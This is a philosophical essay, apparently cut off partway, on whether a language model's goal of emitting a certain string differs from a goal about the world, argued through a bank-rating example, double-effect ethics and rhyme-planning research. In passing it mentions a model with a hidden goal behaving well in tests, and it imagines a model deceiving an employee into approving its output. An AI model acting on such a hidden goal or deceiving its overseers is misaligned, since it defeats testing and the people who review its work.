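# Output strings as states of the world: an objection to separating goals about text from goals about the world

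## Language models, their outputs, and two kinds of goal

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. By repeating this step, it can write answers, essays and computer code. Many people who think about AI safety distinguish systems that aim only to produce certain text from systems that aim to change something in the world, and they consider the first kind safer. One objection is that there is no such difference, because an output string is itself a state of the world.

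### From a context to a string

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a text to continue, called the context, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as this conditional distribution over next tokens. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the model gives Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) at each position i. The product of these terms is the probability of the whole text.

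The model outputs probabilities, so a further procedure has to pick a token. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe two. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "sound" a probability of 80 percent and "at risk" 20 percent as the end of a sentence about a bank (treating each as one token). Greedy decoding will always write "sound", and sampling will write "at risk" about one time in five. The program then adds the chosen token to the context and runs the model again. In a chat system, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains, the context at each step is the user's question and the answer so far.

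The output string is the finished sequence of tokens. Like a sentence, it is abstract, so the same string can appear on a thousand screens at once.

### What training scores

Before a model can do any of this, developers have to set its parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. They start with pretraining on a very large collection of existing text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates the method with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". After "The quick brown fox", training raises the probability of "jumps". The next context includes "jumps" even if the model would have picked another word, and training raises the probability of "over". Xiao and Zhu write the objective as the sum of log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over every position in every training text. The best possible score at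 a position is zero, which requires giving the right token a probability of 1. Giving "jumps" a probability of 0.25 scores about −1.39, and giving it 0.5 scores about −0.69.

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) calls the text in such a collection "passive data." The term fits because the sentence about the fox stays the same whatever probabilities the model assigns. No reader acts on the model's predictions during pretraining, and nothing a reader might do could alter the score.

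In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model generates a string itself, and some procedure gives that string a number, the reward. Developers make high-reward strings more probable by adjusting the parameters θ to raise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where τ is a string that the model generates under θ and R(τ) is its reward.

In the version that uses human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these comparisons. In a common formulation, the probability that people prefer output a to output b depends on the difference between the two rewards, r(a) − r(b). Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 percent. The reward model then scores new outputs, while a penalty keeps the language model from drifting far from its starting version.

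*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) comes close to matching pretraining with goals about text and reinforcement learning with goals about the world. It says that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs "for their downstream effects on evaluator preferences", and that this favours outputs that steer the world. The paper is right that the reward signal comes from evaluators' preferences, but the fitted reward model takes in a string and returns a number, and it can do so without anyone reading the new output. The effect on people came earlier, when the evaluators made the comparisons used to fit the model.

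Some cases are mixed. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model writes out a chain of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an existing text, and it receives a positive reward if the prediction matches and zero otherwise. The method is reinforcement learning, but the prediction is scored against text that someone had already written, so the name of a training method does not determine what the score depends on.

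The question has become more pressing as post-training, the stage that usually includes reinforcement learning, has grown more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A description of language models that mentions only pretraining therefore omits much of what shapes current systems.

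### What counts as a goal

As a working definition, a goal is a target that explains which outputs a system selects. The target is the condition that must hold for the goal to be fulfilled. A good explanation of this kind should still hold when circumstances change, so if the target moves, the system's outputs should change to follow it.

An experiment by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, shows that such explanations are useful but limited. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move, one step at a time, to a marked square. Rotating or reflecting the map made no statistically significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if the marked square explains the moves rather than a fixed habit such as moving right. But when the researchers added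 a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The marked square therefore explains most of the behaviour, but not all of it. Arghal and colleagues add that there is no established method for attributing goals reliably. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which measures how far models use their capabilities towards a given goal, reports that most models are not fully goal-directed.

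Whether a given model has a goal is often uncertain, and the answer may be a matter of degree. The distinction between goals about text and goals about the world does not depend on the answer, because it concerns what each kind of goal would involve if a system had one.

The criterion by which developers trained a system is easily mistaken for the system's goal. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction. A person working on a mathematics problem is nonetheless thinking about mathematics. Similarly, next-token prediction may have shaped a model without being what its internal computation aims at. The comparison establishes that a system's goal can differ from the criterion that shaped it, but not what a particular model aims at, if anything.

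The second kind of goal belongs to someone the text depicts. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short documents by imaginary authors. Some authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both. Nothing in the documents identified the author, but a simple statistical readout of the network's internal state recovered the author's type with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for one type, the network wrote that type's propositions 89 percent of the time. He denies that the network as a whole is an agent with intentions to communicate, since its beliefs change from one sample to the next. But it can write as such an agent would, so a string may express an aim that the system producing it does not have.

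### The intuitive distinction

A question posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, *how would a language model become goal directed?*, illustrates the distinction between the two kinds of goal. The asker accepted that language models might come to exceed human ability, but did not see why they would ever start trying to achieve things in the real world instead of continuing to output predicted text. A commenter replied that such models already pursue a goal during training. The asker agreed that GPT-3, an early large language model, had a goal of sorts, roughly to find the most highly predicted token, but did not consider it an interesting one because "it doesn't imply doing anything in the world".

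Put more exactly, a text-directed goal is one whose fulfilment depends only on which string the system emits. A world-directed goal is one whose fulfilment depends on something other than the string, such as what readers do after reading it. The asker was crediting GPT-3 with a text-directed goal and asking where a world-directed one would come from. (The concession itself may have been too quick, since it takes the training criterion for the goal.)

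Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, answered with five ways a language model could come to behave in a goal-directed way. It may imitate an agent. People may use it to predict which actions would have led to a chosen result. It may come to reason in a goal-directed way because doing so improves its predictions, with unpredictable effects elsewhere. Developers may train it by reinforcement learning to accomplish something, or build a program around it that predicts the consequences of many possible actions and chooses among them.

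Christiano thought the route through better prediction was the most speculative and also the most worrying, because a model with a hidden goal might behave well in tests to further that goal. The asker objected that even imitating an agent "implies a jump by the language model from outputting text to having behavior", and that this jump was what needed explaining. Some months later, another reader was still asking for someone to address this point.

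### Why it would matter

The jump matters because agents with goals about the world may seek influence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems with "goals in the external world", beliefs about that world, and a disposition to do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Whatever its goals, such an agent will usually do better if it continues to exist and has resources and options. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final ones. Power over other people and things looks like such an aim.

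How much follows from this is disputed. Using a formal model of rational choice, Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent aim, but he also shows that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about its final goals. He argues that the claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He argues that even if power would help an agent achieve a goal, this does not show that the agent will pursue power, let alone pursue it to the point of catastrophe, because agents usually care about several things at once. For example, he would not rob a bank, even though money would serve many of his own goals.

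Thorstad's argument does not refute the weaker claim that a system with a world-directed goal often has some reason to gain influence over whatever its goal concerns, even if other considerations may outweigh that reason. This claim is enough for the distinction between the two kinds of goal to matter, because a system that aims only to emit a certain string may have no such reason. It can already emit the string, and more money or a larger audience would not help it do so.

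Proposals for safer AI draw on this contrast. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and recommends building a system that explains and predicts without agency. The 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor develops the proposal with consequence-blind training, which scores predictions without regard to their effects. If every goal about text were a goal about the world, the phrase "goals in the external world" would exclude nothing, and a predictor that aimed at particular outputs would count as an agent in Tarsney's sense whenever it had beliefs and acted on them.

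### The bank

An example makes the two kinds of goal easier to compare. Each morning a language model publishes one line about a bank, either "sound" or "at risk". Depositors read the line and may withdraw their money. By evening the bank has survived or failed.

Such a model might have a text-directed goal, such as that the line reads "sound", or a world-directed goal, such as that the bank survives. It might also have an accuracy goal, that the line is correct, where "sound" is correct if the bank survives and "at risk" is correct if it fails. Whether the accuracy goal is fulfilled depends on both the string and the world.

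| Line published | Bank | Target: the line reads "sound" | Target: the bank survives | Target: the line is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sound" | survives | fulfilled | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| "sound" | fails | fulfilled | unfulfilled | unfulfilled |
| "at risk" | survives | unfulfilled | fulfilled | unfulfilled |
| "at risk" | fails | unfulfilled | unfulfilled | fulfilled |

We can tell whether the text-directed goal is fulfilled by reading only the published line. To check the survival goal we have to look at the bank, and to check the accuracy goal we have to look at both the line and the bank.

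Goals that people describe as being about text can belong in the last column. One contributor to the forum thread imagined a model whose goal was to pass a Turing test, defined by a survey in which people judge whether its text resembles human writing. The model could improve its text, but it could also change what the respondents think, or change how people write so that their writing is easier to match. Whether the model passes therefore depends on the respondents and on how people write, as well as on the text.

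The goal of publishing "sound" is met as soon as the line appears, so it seems free of this complication. But depositors read the line, and what they read may determine whether the bank is still open that evening. The objection is that emitting a string is a physical event with effects, so a goal that the system emit a certain string is already a goal that the world be a certain way. On this view, no goals concern only text, and a system that aims at its own outputs aims at the world just as much as one that aims to save the bank.

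## The objection, premise by premise

### Strings and inscriptions

To assess the objection, we need to know whether "the string" means the abstract sequence or its inscriptions, which are its physical occurrences in a computer's memory, in a log file or on a screen. If the model in the bank example publishes "sound" on Monday and again on Tuesday, it emits the same abstract sequence both times but produces new inscriptions each time.

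Philosophers make the same distinction for words. In the encyclopedia entry *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman imagines a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types, which are abstract words, and four if we count tokens, which are particular marks on the paper. (This sense of "token" is unrelated to the units of text that language models process, so "inscription" is the safer term.) C. S. Peirce, the philosopher who introduced the distinction in 1906, observed that a printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the", although English has only one word "the", which nobody can see on a page or hear in a voice. Liebesman explains that when Peirce denied that types exist, he meant only that they have no causal properties, because he reserved "exist" for things that react with their surroundings.

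Some people dispute that words are abstract, since words, unlike numbers, have histories. "The" does not seem to have existed before Middle English, and people used to spell "doubt" as "dout". Linda Wetzel, who wrote an earlier version of the entry, pointed out that a word cannot simply be a sequence of letters, since "color" and "colour" are the same word. Output strings avoid most of these difficulties and are in this respect more like numbers than words, because a string is simply a sequence, and changing one token gives a different string.

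Most strings have no inscriptions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, different strings of ten tokens, and computers will only ever write out a tiny fraction of them.

Whether a physical object is an inscription of a string also depends on things outside the object. Dots and dashes spell English words only because of Morse code. For this reason the philosophers Hugly and Sayward, whose view Liebesman discusses, held that being an inscription involves an object, an expression, a language, and a system for writing the language down. Others treat the language as a further fact about the inscription. On either view, the voltages in a memory chip are an inscription of "sound" only because of how the surrounding machinery reads them.

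### The argument in five steps

The objection turns up in online discussions more than in papers, and it does not seem to have a standard published form. Reconstructed as an argument, it has five steps:

1. Emitting a string is a physical event.
2. This event has effects.
3. A goal that a system emit a certain string is fulfilled by a state of the world, namely one in which the system has emitted it.
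4. So a goal that a system emit a certain string is a goal about the world.
5. So it does not differ in kind from a goal about banks or people.

One of the closest existing statements is an online comment on a proposal to use language models purely as predictors. The commenter compared such a model to an actor, who plays a part on stage but works and earns a salary in the real world. The commenter also said that real systems inevitably shape their surroundings. For example, people pick up ChatGPT's writing style by using it.

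The comparison with an actor supports the first two steps well, but it supports the conclusion less. A performance of *Hamlet* is a real event that affects real people. But an actor who plays a murderer does not want anyone dead, and we cannot tell from the fact that the performance is a physical event whether the actor wants applause, the salary or only to get the lines right. Similarly, if users pick up a model's style, this is an effect of its outputs, but it remains an open question whether the model selects those outputs to produce that effect.

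### Emission and its effects

It is hard to deny that emitting a string is a physical event. To emit "sound", the bank's computer has to change the state of its memory and send a signal to other machines. Although a string can exist without any inscription, on the usual view of abstract objects, a system has to produce an inscription to emit one.

The claim that the event has effects is also true, though the effects are sometimes tiny. Even if no depositor ever looks at the line, writing it uses electricity and warms a processor. The argument does not require large effects.

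One might object that text on its own does nothing. Wentworth (2023), in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, argues that people who test language models often confuse text with what the text is about. In his example, a user writes that they need to shut the model down, and the model replies that it will not resist. Some people treat this as evidence that the model would allow a shutdown. But nobody in the exchange has tried to shut anything down, which a user would presumably do by clearing the history or stopping the program. Wentworth accepts that text can lead to physical action in a system such as AutoGPT, in which a language model writes plans for itself and carries them out by sending commands to other software. He thinks the relevant question there is what the system would do if it observed that someone was about to turn it off.

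This is a good reason not to infer a text's effects from its meaning, since describing a bank rescue does not rescue a bank, but it doesn't show that the text has no effects. The model's reply in the example may reassure the user, even though it stops no program. The case does help the other side, however, because a string's effects depend on what the system is connected to. The same string may move money in one system and only add to a log file in another, and a goal of emitting the string is fulfilled equally well in both.

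### A goal about the abstract sequence alone

A defender of the distinction might challenge the third step by saying that a goal about text concerns the abstract sequence rather than any inscription of it. The sequence is a type in Peirce's sense, and types have no causal properties, so a goal about one would seem to have nothing to do with the physical world.

It is unclear what fulfilling such a goal would involve. If abstract sequences exist independently of their inscriptions, the sequence "sound" exists and has five letters whatever the bank's computer does. But a goal's target has to explain why the system emits one string rather than another, and a condition that holds whatever the system emits cannot explain that.

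Some philosophers hold instead that a type does not exist apart from its instances. On this view, a system could create a new string only by producing an inscription of it, which is again a physical event. Neither view of abstract objects therefore helps the defender.

Abstract sequences still help specify the target. Arithmetic determines that a calculator should display "56" in answer to 7 × 8, and no change to the physical world would make "57" right. But whether the calculator displays "56" depends on physical facts, such as whether its battery is charged. Similarly, we can state which strings would fulfil a text-directed goal without mentioning anything physical, but fulfilling it requires a physical event.

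So the third step stands, and the fourth follows from it, provided that "about the world" means only that whether a goal is fulfilled depends on how the world is. But in this sense, every goal that a system could succeed or fail at is about the world. Even when someone adds up a column of figures in their head, success depends on what happens in their brain. The definition of a text-directed goal already allows for this, since which string a system emits is a fact about the world. The objector has shown that text-directed and world-directed goals depend on different facts about the same world, and that "text-directed" does not mean "outside the physical world".

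### The missing premise

The fifth step does not follow from the fourth. Two goals can both be about the world and still differ in important ways, just as a loan and a gift are both transfers of money but only the loan leaves a debt. To conclude that the goal of publishing "sound" is no different in kind from the goal of saving the bank, the objector needs to connect emitting that word to what happens to the bank.

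The objection is missing a premise. The most natural candidate is that if an agent wants A, and A is identical with B or causes B, then the agent wants B. A system that wants a string emitted would then also want the physical event of emitting it, and whatever that event causes.

Applied to causes, this premise proves too much. Publishing "sound" warms the processor, so the system would want a warmer processor. If the line calms some depositors and alarms others who find the reassurance suspicious, the system would want both effects. The premise also removes distinctions that the objector presumably wants to keep. Suppose publishing "sound" saves the bank and thereby ruins an investor who has bet on its failure. One system publishes the line to save the bank, and another publishes it to ruin the investor. If wanting carried over to every effect, both systems would have both goals, and we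 could no longer say how they differ.

The part about identity looks more plausible. If emitting the string is a certain physical event, it seems that a system could not want one without wanting the other. The standard reply is the story of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother. He had left the city where he grew up to avoid doing that. Jocasta was his mother, so marrying Jocasta and marrying his mother were the same event, and whether he wanted it depends on how we describe it.

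McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives a similar case about intention. A pilot intends to bomb the civilians in a city, not knowing that his cousins are among them. He does not intend to bomb his cousins.

An objector can answer that in another sense Oedipus did want to marry his mother, since the woman he wanted to marry was his mother. English allows this way of speaking, but wants in this sense are a poor guide to behaviour. Only a desire to "marry Jocasta" explains what Oedipus did. If we predicted his behaviour from a desire to marry his mother, we would expect him to be pleased when he learned who she was.

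The idea that a system wants a particular event faces a further difficulty. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that intentions are aimed at kinds of event, because nobody can think about a particular event that has not happened yet. Before the line appears, the bank's system can aim at an emission of "sound", but not at the specific emission that will occur at nine o'clock and turn out to have certain effects. If Bennett is right, the system cannot want a particular event in advance, so its goal can only describe a kind of event.

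### One action under many descriptions

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an example of this pattern. A man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson held that the man has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. The man's reason for acting, that he wanted the light on, explains his flipping the switch but not his alerting the prowler, even though these were the same action.

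Oedipus and the man at the switch each lacked a piece of information, which limits what their cases can show. A capable language model may know that depositors read its line, and the two cases do not settle whether it must then want what it expects them to do.

A case from Elizabeth Anscombe's influential study of intention bears directly on this. A man pumps drinking water to a house. Somebody has poisoned the source, and the people in the house will die. Anscombe treats moving his arm up and down, operating the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the household as descriptions of a single action. In one version, the man knows about the poison but does not care about it, and is doing his usual job to earn his wages. Anscombe concludes that he fills the cistern intentionally but does not intentionally fill it with poisoned water, because the poison is no part of his reason for pumping.

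Most people will think this man behaves terribly, and they are surely right, because he could stop but lets people die for a day's wages. But whether he is to blame is a separate question from what he wants, and what he wants affects what he would do next. Even if he and someone who wants the household dead have so far done exactly the same thing with the same knowledge, they would act differently if the household switched to bottled water. The person who wants them dead would have to find another method, while the man who wants his wages would go on pumping.

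Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way we narrow the description of an action to a bodily movement or widen it to include what the movement caused. We can say that the man moved a handle or that he killed a household. The objector may widen the description of the model's action in the same way. If publishing "sound" kept depositors calm and the bank stayed open, then the model calmed the depositors and kept the bank open. But widening the description of the action does not widen the description of the goal. The following table applies this to one emission of the line.

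| What the model did | Is the description true? | Does it give the model's reason, if the target is that the line reads "sound"? | Does it give the model's reason, if the target is that the bank survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| warmed a processor | yes | no | no |
| published "sound" | yes | yes | yes, as a means |
| calmed the depositors | yes | no | yes, as a means |
| kept the bank open | yes | no | yes |

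The objection is persuasive because the second column is the same in every row. The other two columns differ in the rows about depositors and about the bank.

### The closeness problem

The objector's best reply is that this way of describing goals would let anyone escape responsibility for anything by describing their aims narrowly enough. Moral philosophers call this the closeness problem, and they have argued about it for decades in connection with the doctrine of double effect.

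According to this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The usual example has two pilots. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory and foresees that civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrender. Under the doctrine, the terror bomber acts wrongly because he intends the deaths, while the tactical bomber only foresees them.

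Bennett challenged this by arguing that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. As *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) summarises the argument, his strategy would be unaffected if they came back to life afterwards. McMahan adds a more realistic version, in which the civilians hide in deep shelters without their government's knowledge. If an agent intends only what is strictly necessary for the plan, then even the terror bomber does not intend to kill anybody.

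Philippa Foot had described a case that makes this look absurd. A party of cave explorers is trapped by a fat man stuck in the entrance while the water rises behind them, and they have a stick of dynamite. Foot imagined them arguing that they did not want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She thought that defenders of the doctrine should reject this excuse because his death is too close to what the explorers are aiming at, but she acknowledged that it would be hard to say how close is too close. As Stuchlik (2021) explains in *The Closeness Problem*, intentions are so fine-grained that an agent need hardly ever intend harm. The doctrine therefore needs a criterion for when a harm is too close to what the agent intends, and this has proved extremely difficult to provide.

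An objector can apply the same reasoning to the bank. Suppose a model publishes "at risk" and correctly predicts that this will start a run. Saying that its goal was only to produce the string, and not to cause the run, sounds like the explorers' excuse.

One possible response is that the terror bomber does intend the deaths, because killing the civilians is how he makes them seem dead. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives this answer but sets aside more sophisticated cases. McMahan thinks it causes a problem even in the simple case. Suppose someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower. Many followers of Thomas Aquinas, to whom philosophers usually trace the doctrine, hold that the defender may intend only to stop the attacker, although the flames will certainly kill him. If killing is the bomber's means of making people seem dead, killing also seems to be the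 defender's means of stopping the attacker.

But suppose we accept the answer and apply it to the bank. The bomber needs the appearance of death and creates it by causing actual death, so the death comes before the appearance. Before a system emits a string, its memory states change and it sends signals. If a system intends its means, then a system that wants to emit "at risk" intends these physical events, as the fourth step of the objection would suggest. The run on the bank comes after the emission, so it is not a means of emitting the string, and the argument about means gives us no reason to count it as intended.

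The objector could still say that the run is "close" to the emission in another sense, because depositors may react within seconds and completely predictably. But if certainty and speed were enough for closeness, the tactical bomber would also intend the deaths near the factory, and the difference between the two pilots would disappear.

### Testing a narrow description

Fine descriptions are also less convenient than they seem, because we can test them. Bennett proposed asking each pilot whether he would still have flown if he had believed that no civilians would die. If we change only this belief, both pilots still fly, because the terror bomber still believes, inconsistently, that morale will collapse. If we also change every belief causally connected with it, neither flies, because the tactical bomber infers from the absence of deaths that his bombs will not destroy the factory. The pilots'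 answers differ only if we also change their beliefs about the effects of the deaths but not their beliefs about the causes. In that case, only the terror bomber calls off the raid.

We can ask the same question about a model that publishes "sound". Suppose it came to believe that the line would calm nobody, and updated its expectations about later events accordingly. A model that aims at the bank's survival would no longer have a reason to publish the line, but one that aims only at publishing the line still would.

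Bennett accepted that the difference between the pilots is real but could not see why it should matter morally. His doubt does not affect the distinction between text-directed and world-directed goals, which holds if the systems would behave differently.

The test also limits how far anyone can redescribe a goal. An objector might say that if aims are so easy to narrow, even the system that wants to save the bank really wants only a line in the regulator's register that reads "open", and its goal is as textual as the other one. That narrow description is right if a forged entry would satisfy the system, and false if it would not. If a forgery would satisfy it, the system was never trying to save the bank, though its goal would still be world-directed, since the register is not the system's own output.

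A narrow goal can still be harmful. Bennett's terror bomber needs people only to seem dead, but he will kill them if bombs are the means he has. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to publish "at risk" may cause the closure of a bank that would otherwise have survived.

### Quinn's answer and its critics

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tries to rescue the doctrine without appealing to closeness. He gives up the claim that the terror bomber must intend the deaths. It is enough that the bomber intends to affect the civilians in some way, and that this in fact harms them. Quinn calls agency direct when an agent deliberately involves people in something to further a purpose by way of their involvement, and they come to harm at least partly as a result. Agency is indirect when the agent intends nothing of this kind for the victims, or when what the agent intends does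 not contribute to the harm. The terror bomber clearly intends that the civilians "be violently impacted by the explosion of ..." (Quinn, quoted by McMahan). The tactical bomber intends nothing like this for the people near the factory. Quinn finds direct agency objectionable because the agent presumes that other people are available for the agent's purposes.

On Quinn's account, the model that publishes "sound" to keep depositors calm is using the depositors, and if they lose their savings as a result, this is direct agency. If depositors play no part in the model's reasons for emitting the string, any harm to them is indirect. This matches the distinction between goals about the world and goals about text until a model with a text-directed goal has to use a person to emit its string. Suppose an employee has to approve each line before it appears, and the model deceives her into approving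 this one. The model's goal is still only that the line reads "sound", but it has deliberately involved her in its plan, and if she loses her job over it, Quinn would count the harm as direct.

Quinn's critics doubt that he has avoided the closeness problem. Fischer and colleagues imagine that Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he makes Sam leave by inventing a story about music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something to further his own purpose, and Sam died as a result, so this is direct agency on Quinn's account, although the doctrine plainly should not condemn Jack. Quinn could reply that the harm has to come from the very aspect of the plan that served Jack's purpose, which was Sam's absence from the library and not his being on the road. But the terror bomber can make the same reply, because the appearance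 of death served his purpose and the deaths themselves did not. Fischer and colleagues argue that to condemn the bomber without condemning Jack, Quinn would have to say how close the connection between the intended involvement and the harm must be.

McMahan, who regards his paper as a friendly revision of Quinn's view, compares two people who each ask a rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows. In both cases, lightning kills the uncle. One person ignored the tiny risk, and the other hoped he would be killed, in order to inherit. The request, the storm and the chance of a strike are the same, and only the intention differs, but both cases fall into the same class on Quinn's account. McMahan considers this a fault, since the difference in intention seems to transform the morality of what they did. Applied to the bank, the example suggests that two models could publish the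 same line in the same circumstances, one because of the string and the other in the hope of a run, and that no one could tell which was which from that morning's events.

Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the attempts to solve the closeness problem in 2015 and concluded that they fall short. They also criticised the idea, often behind the doctrine, that one must not aim at evil. If "evil" means wrongdoing, the idea is circular as an explanation of why an action is wrong. If it means whatever is bad for someone, aiming at it does not seem wrong in itself, as when a surgeon amputates a leg to save a patient's life. Their conclusion is contested. Stuchlik (2017) replied to them in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect*, while *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* combines two versions of the objection into a dilemma and argues that nobody has solved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia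 of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

If Nelkin and Rickless are right, both sides of the debate about strings lose an argument. Nobody could excuse a system, or declare it safe, simply because its goal was only a string and not the harm the string was bound to cause. But the objector could no longer use closeness to argue from a goal about the string to a goal about the bank, because "too close to the string to be a separate matter" would be as undefined for bank runs as it is for deaths in a cave. Their point about aiming at evil affects neither side, because whether a goal is text-directed does not depend on whether anyone should condemn it.

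### What the defender still owes

The defender can therefore accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, but this only partly succeeds, because the distinction now depends on the description under which a system selects its outputs, and people are not reliable judges of such descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people were more likely to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally if they disapproved of it. After a bank run, many people would probably be inclined to say that the model had wanted it. Ordinary words for outputs are also ambiguous. To "publish" a line may mean only to emit it, or to put it before readers, in which case part of the target is that somebody can read it.

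A defender of the distinction needs a criterion that sorts targets without denying that strings are physical. Its answer must not depend on how we describe the target or how bad the results are. There are three main candidates. The first is causal distance, the number of steps between the output and the target, which researchers represent with causal diagrams. The second is the modelled boundary, the line in a system's own model of the world between what its outputs can and cannot affect. The third is how much of the world the goal depends on and covers, meaning which differences between possible courses of events would count as success or failure, and over how many outputs, places and times. On this third measure, a goal that one line read "sound" this morning may differ greatly from a goal that the line continue to read "sound" for ever.

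## Causal distance between the output and the target

The simplest criterion is how far the target lies from the output. On this view, a goal is about text if its target comes soon after the output in the chain of causes and effects, and about the world if its target comes much later. The bank example gives this chain:

choice → string → depositors → bank

Each arrow means that the item on its left affects the item on its right, and the chain begins with the system's choice of a line. ("String" here means the physical fact that one string appears rather than another.) Publishing "sound" is one step from the choice, and saving the bank is three steps away. A defender who separates the two kinds of goal by counting steps can agree that emitting a string is a physical event and still explain why the bank seems to be a different sort of target.

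### Counting steps and measuring time

The number of steps depends on who draws the diagram. We could insert a screen, the light from the screen, the depositors' eyes and their beliefs between the string and the depositors, which would put the bank seven steps from the choice. We could also insert the computer's memory, a network cable and a web server before the string, which would put the string four steps from the choice, further than the bank was in the first diagram. The string comes before the bank in every version, but this order only shows that one target is nearer than another. It doesn't show where goals about text end and goals about the world begin.

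Measuring time instead of steps avoids this problem but sorts some goals wrongly. Suppose a language model outputs a command to delete a file, and the surrounding program runs it a few milliseconds after the last token, before anyone could have read it. If the goal is for the file to be gone, it is about the world despite the short delay, because the model could output the same string and fail if the file were protected against deletion.

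In the opposite case, a system selects a target well in advance, but the target concerns only text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose one word after another and look for a rhyme only at the end.

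To check, they built a second network that approximates the model's internal computation using "features", units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, it changed the words in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". When they suppressed both words and strengthened a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, the likely last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. For example, a line about moonlight that had ended in "night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

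Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and they warn that their methods give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other models seem to plan less. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. They found short-range planning in the open Qwen-3 models. For instance, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" because it was already representing "accountant". But in couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead, though they rhymed more than half the time.

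Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced a model's internal state at the line break with the state from a run with a different rhyme. This redirected the rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which continued to rely on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) likewise reports that steering at the line break has a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

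Rhyme is a counterexample to a rule based on distance. After Claude has settled on "rabbit", it still has to write "His hunger was like a starving", one token at a time, so the target is many steps away and takes longer to reach than the deletion of a file. But whether the couplet rhymes is still a fact about the string the model emits. Ma and Rui checked their models' rhymes by looking up the words in a pronouncing dictionary, without asking any readers. A rule based on distance would wrongly count the file deletion as closer to text than the rhyme.

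### Position on a path

After making its choice, the model only has to write more of its own string to complete the rhyme, but deleting the file requires something to happen on a disk after the string is complete. This suggests using position on the causal path, rather than distance, to separate the two kinds of goal.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to make this precise using causal influence diagrams, which are networks of nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node represents what the agent chooses, and a utility node represents how well the agent does by its own objective, expressed as a number. All other nodes are ordinary variables, such as the depositors' reaction. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing, given what it observes, and an optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

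The bank diagram has no utility node yet, and where we attach one depends on the goal. If the target is that the line reads "sound", utility depends on the string, and the depositors are on a side branch:

choice → string → utility

string → depositors → bank

If the target is that the bank survives, everything is on one path:

choice → string → depositors → bank → utility

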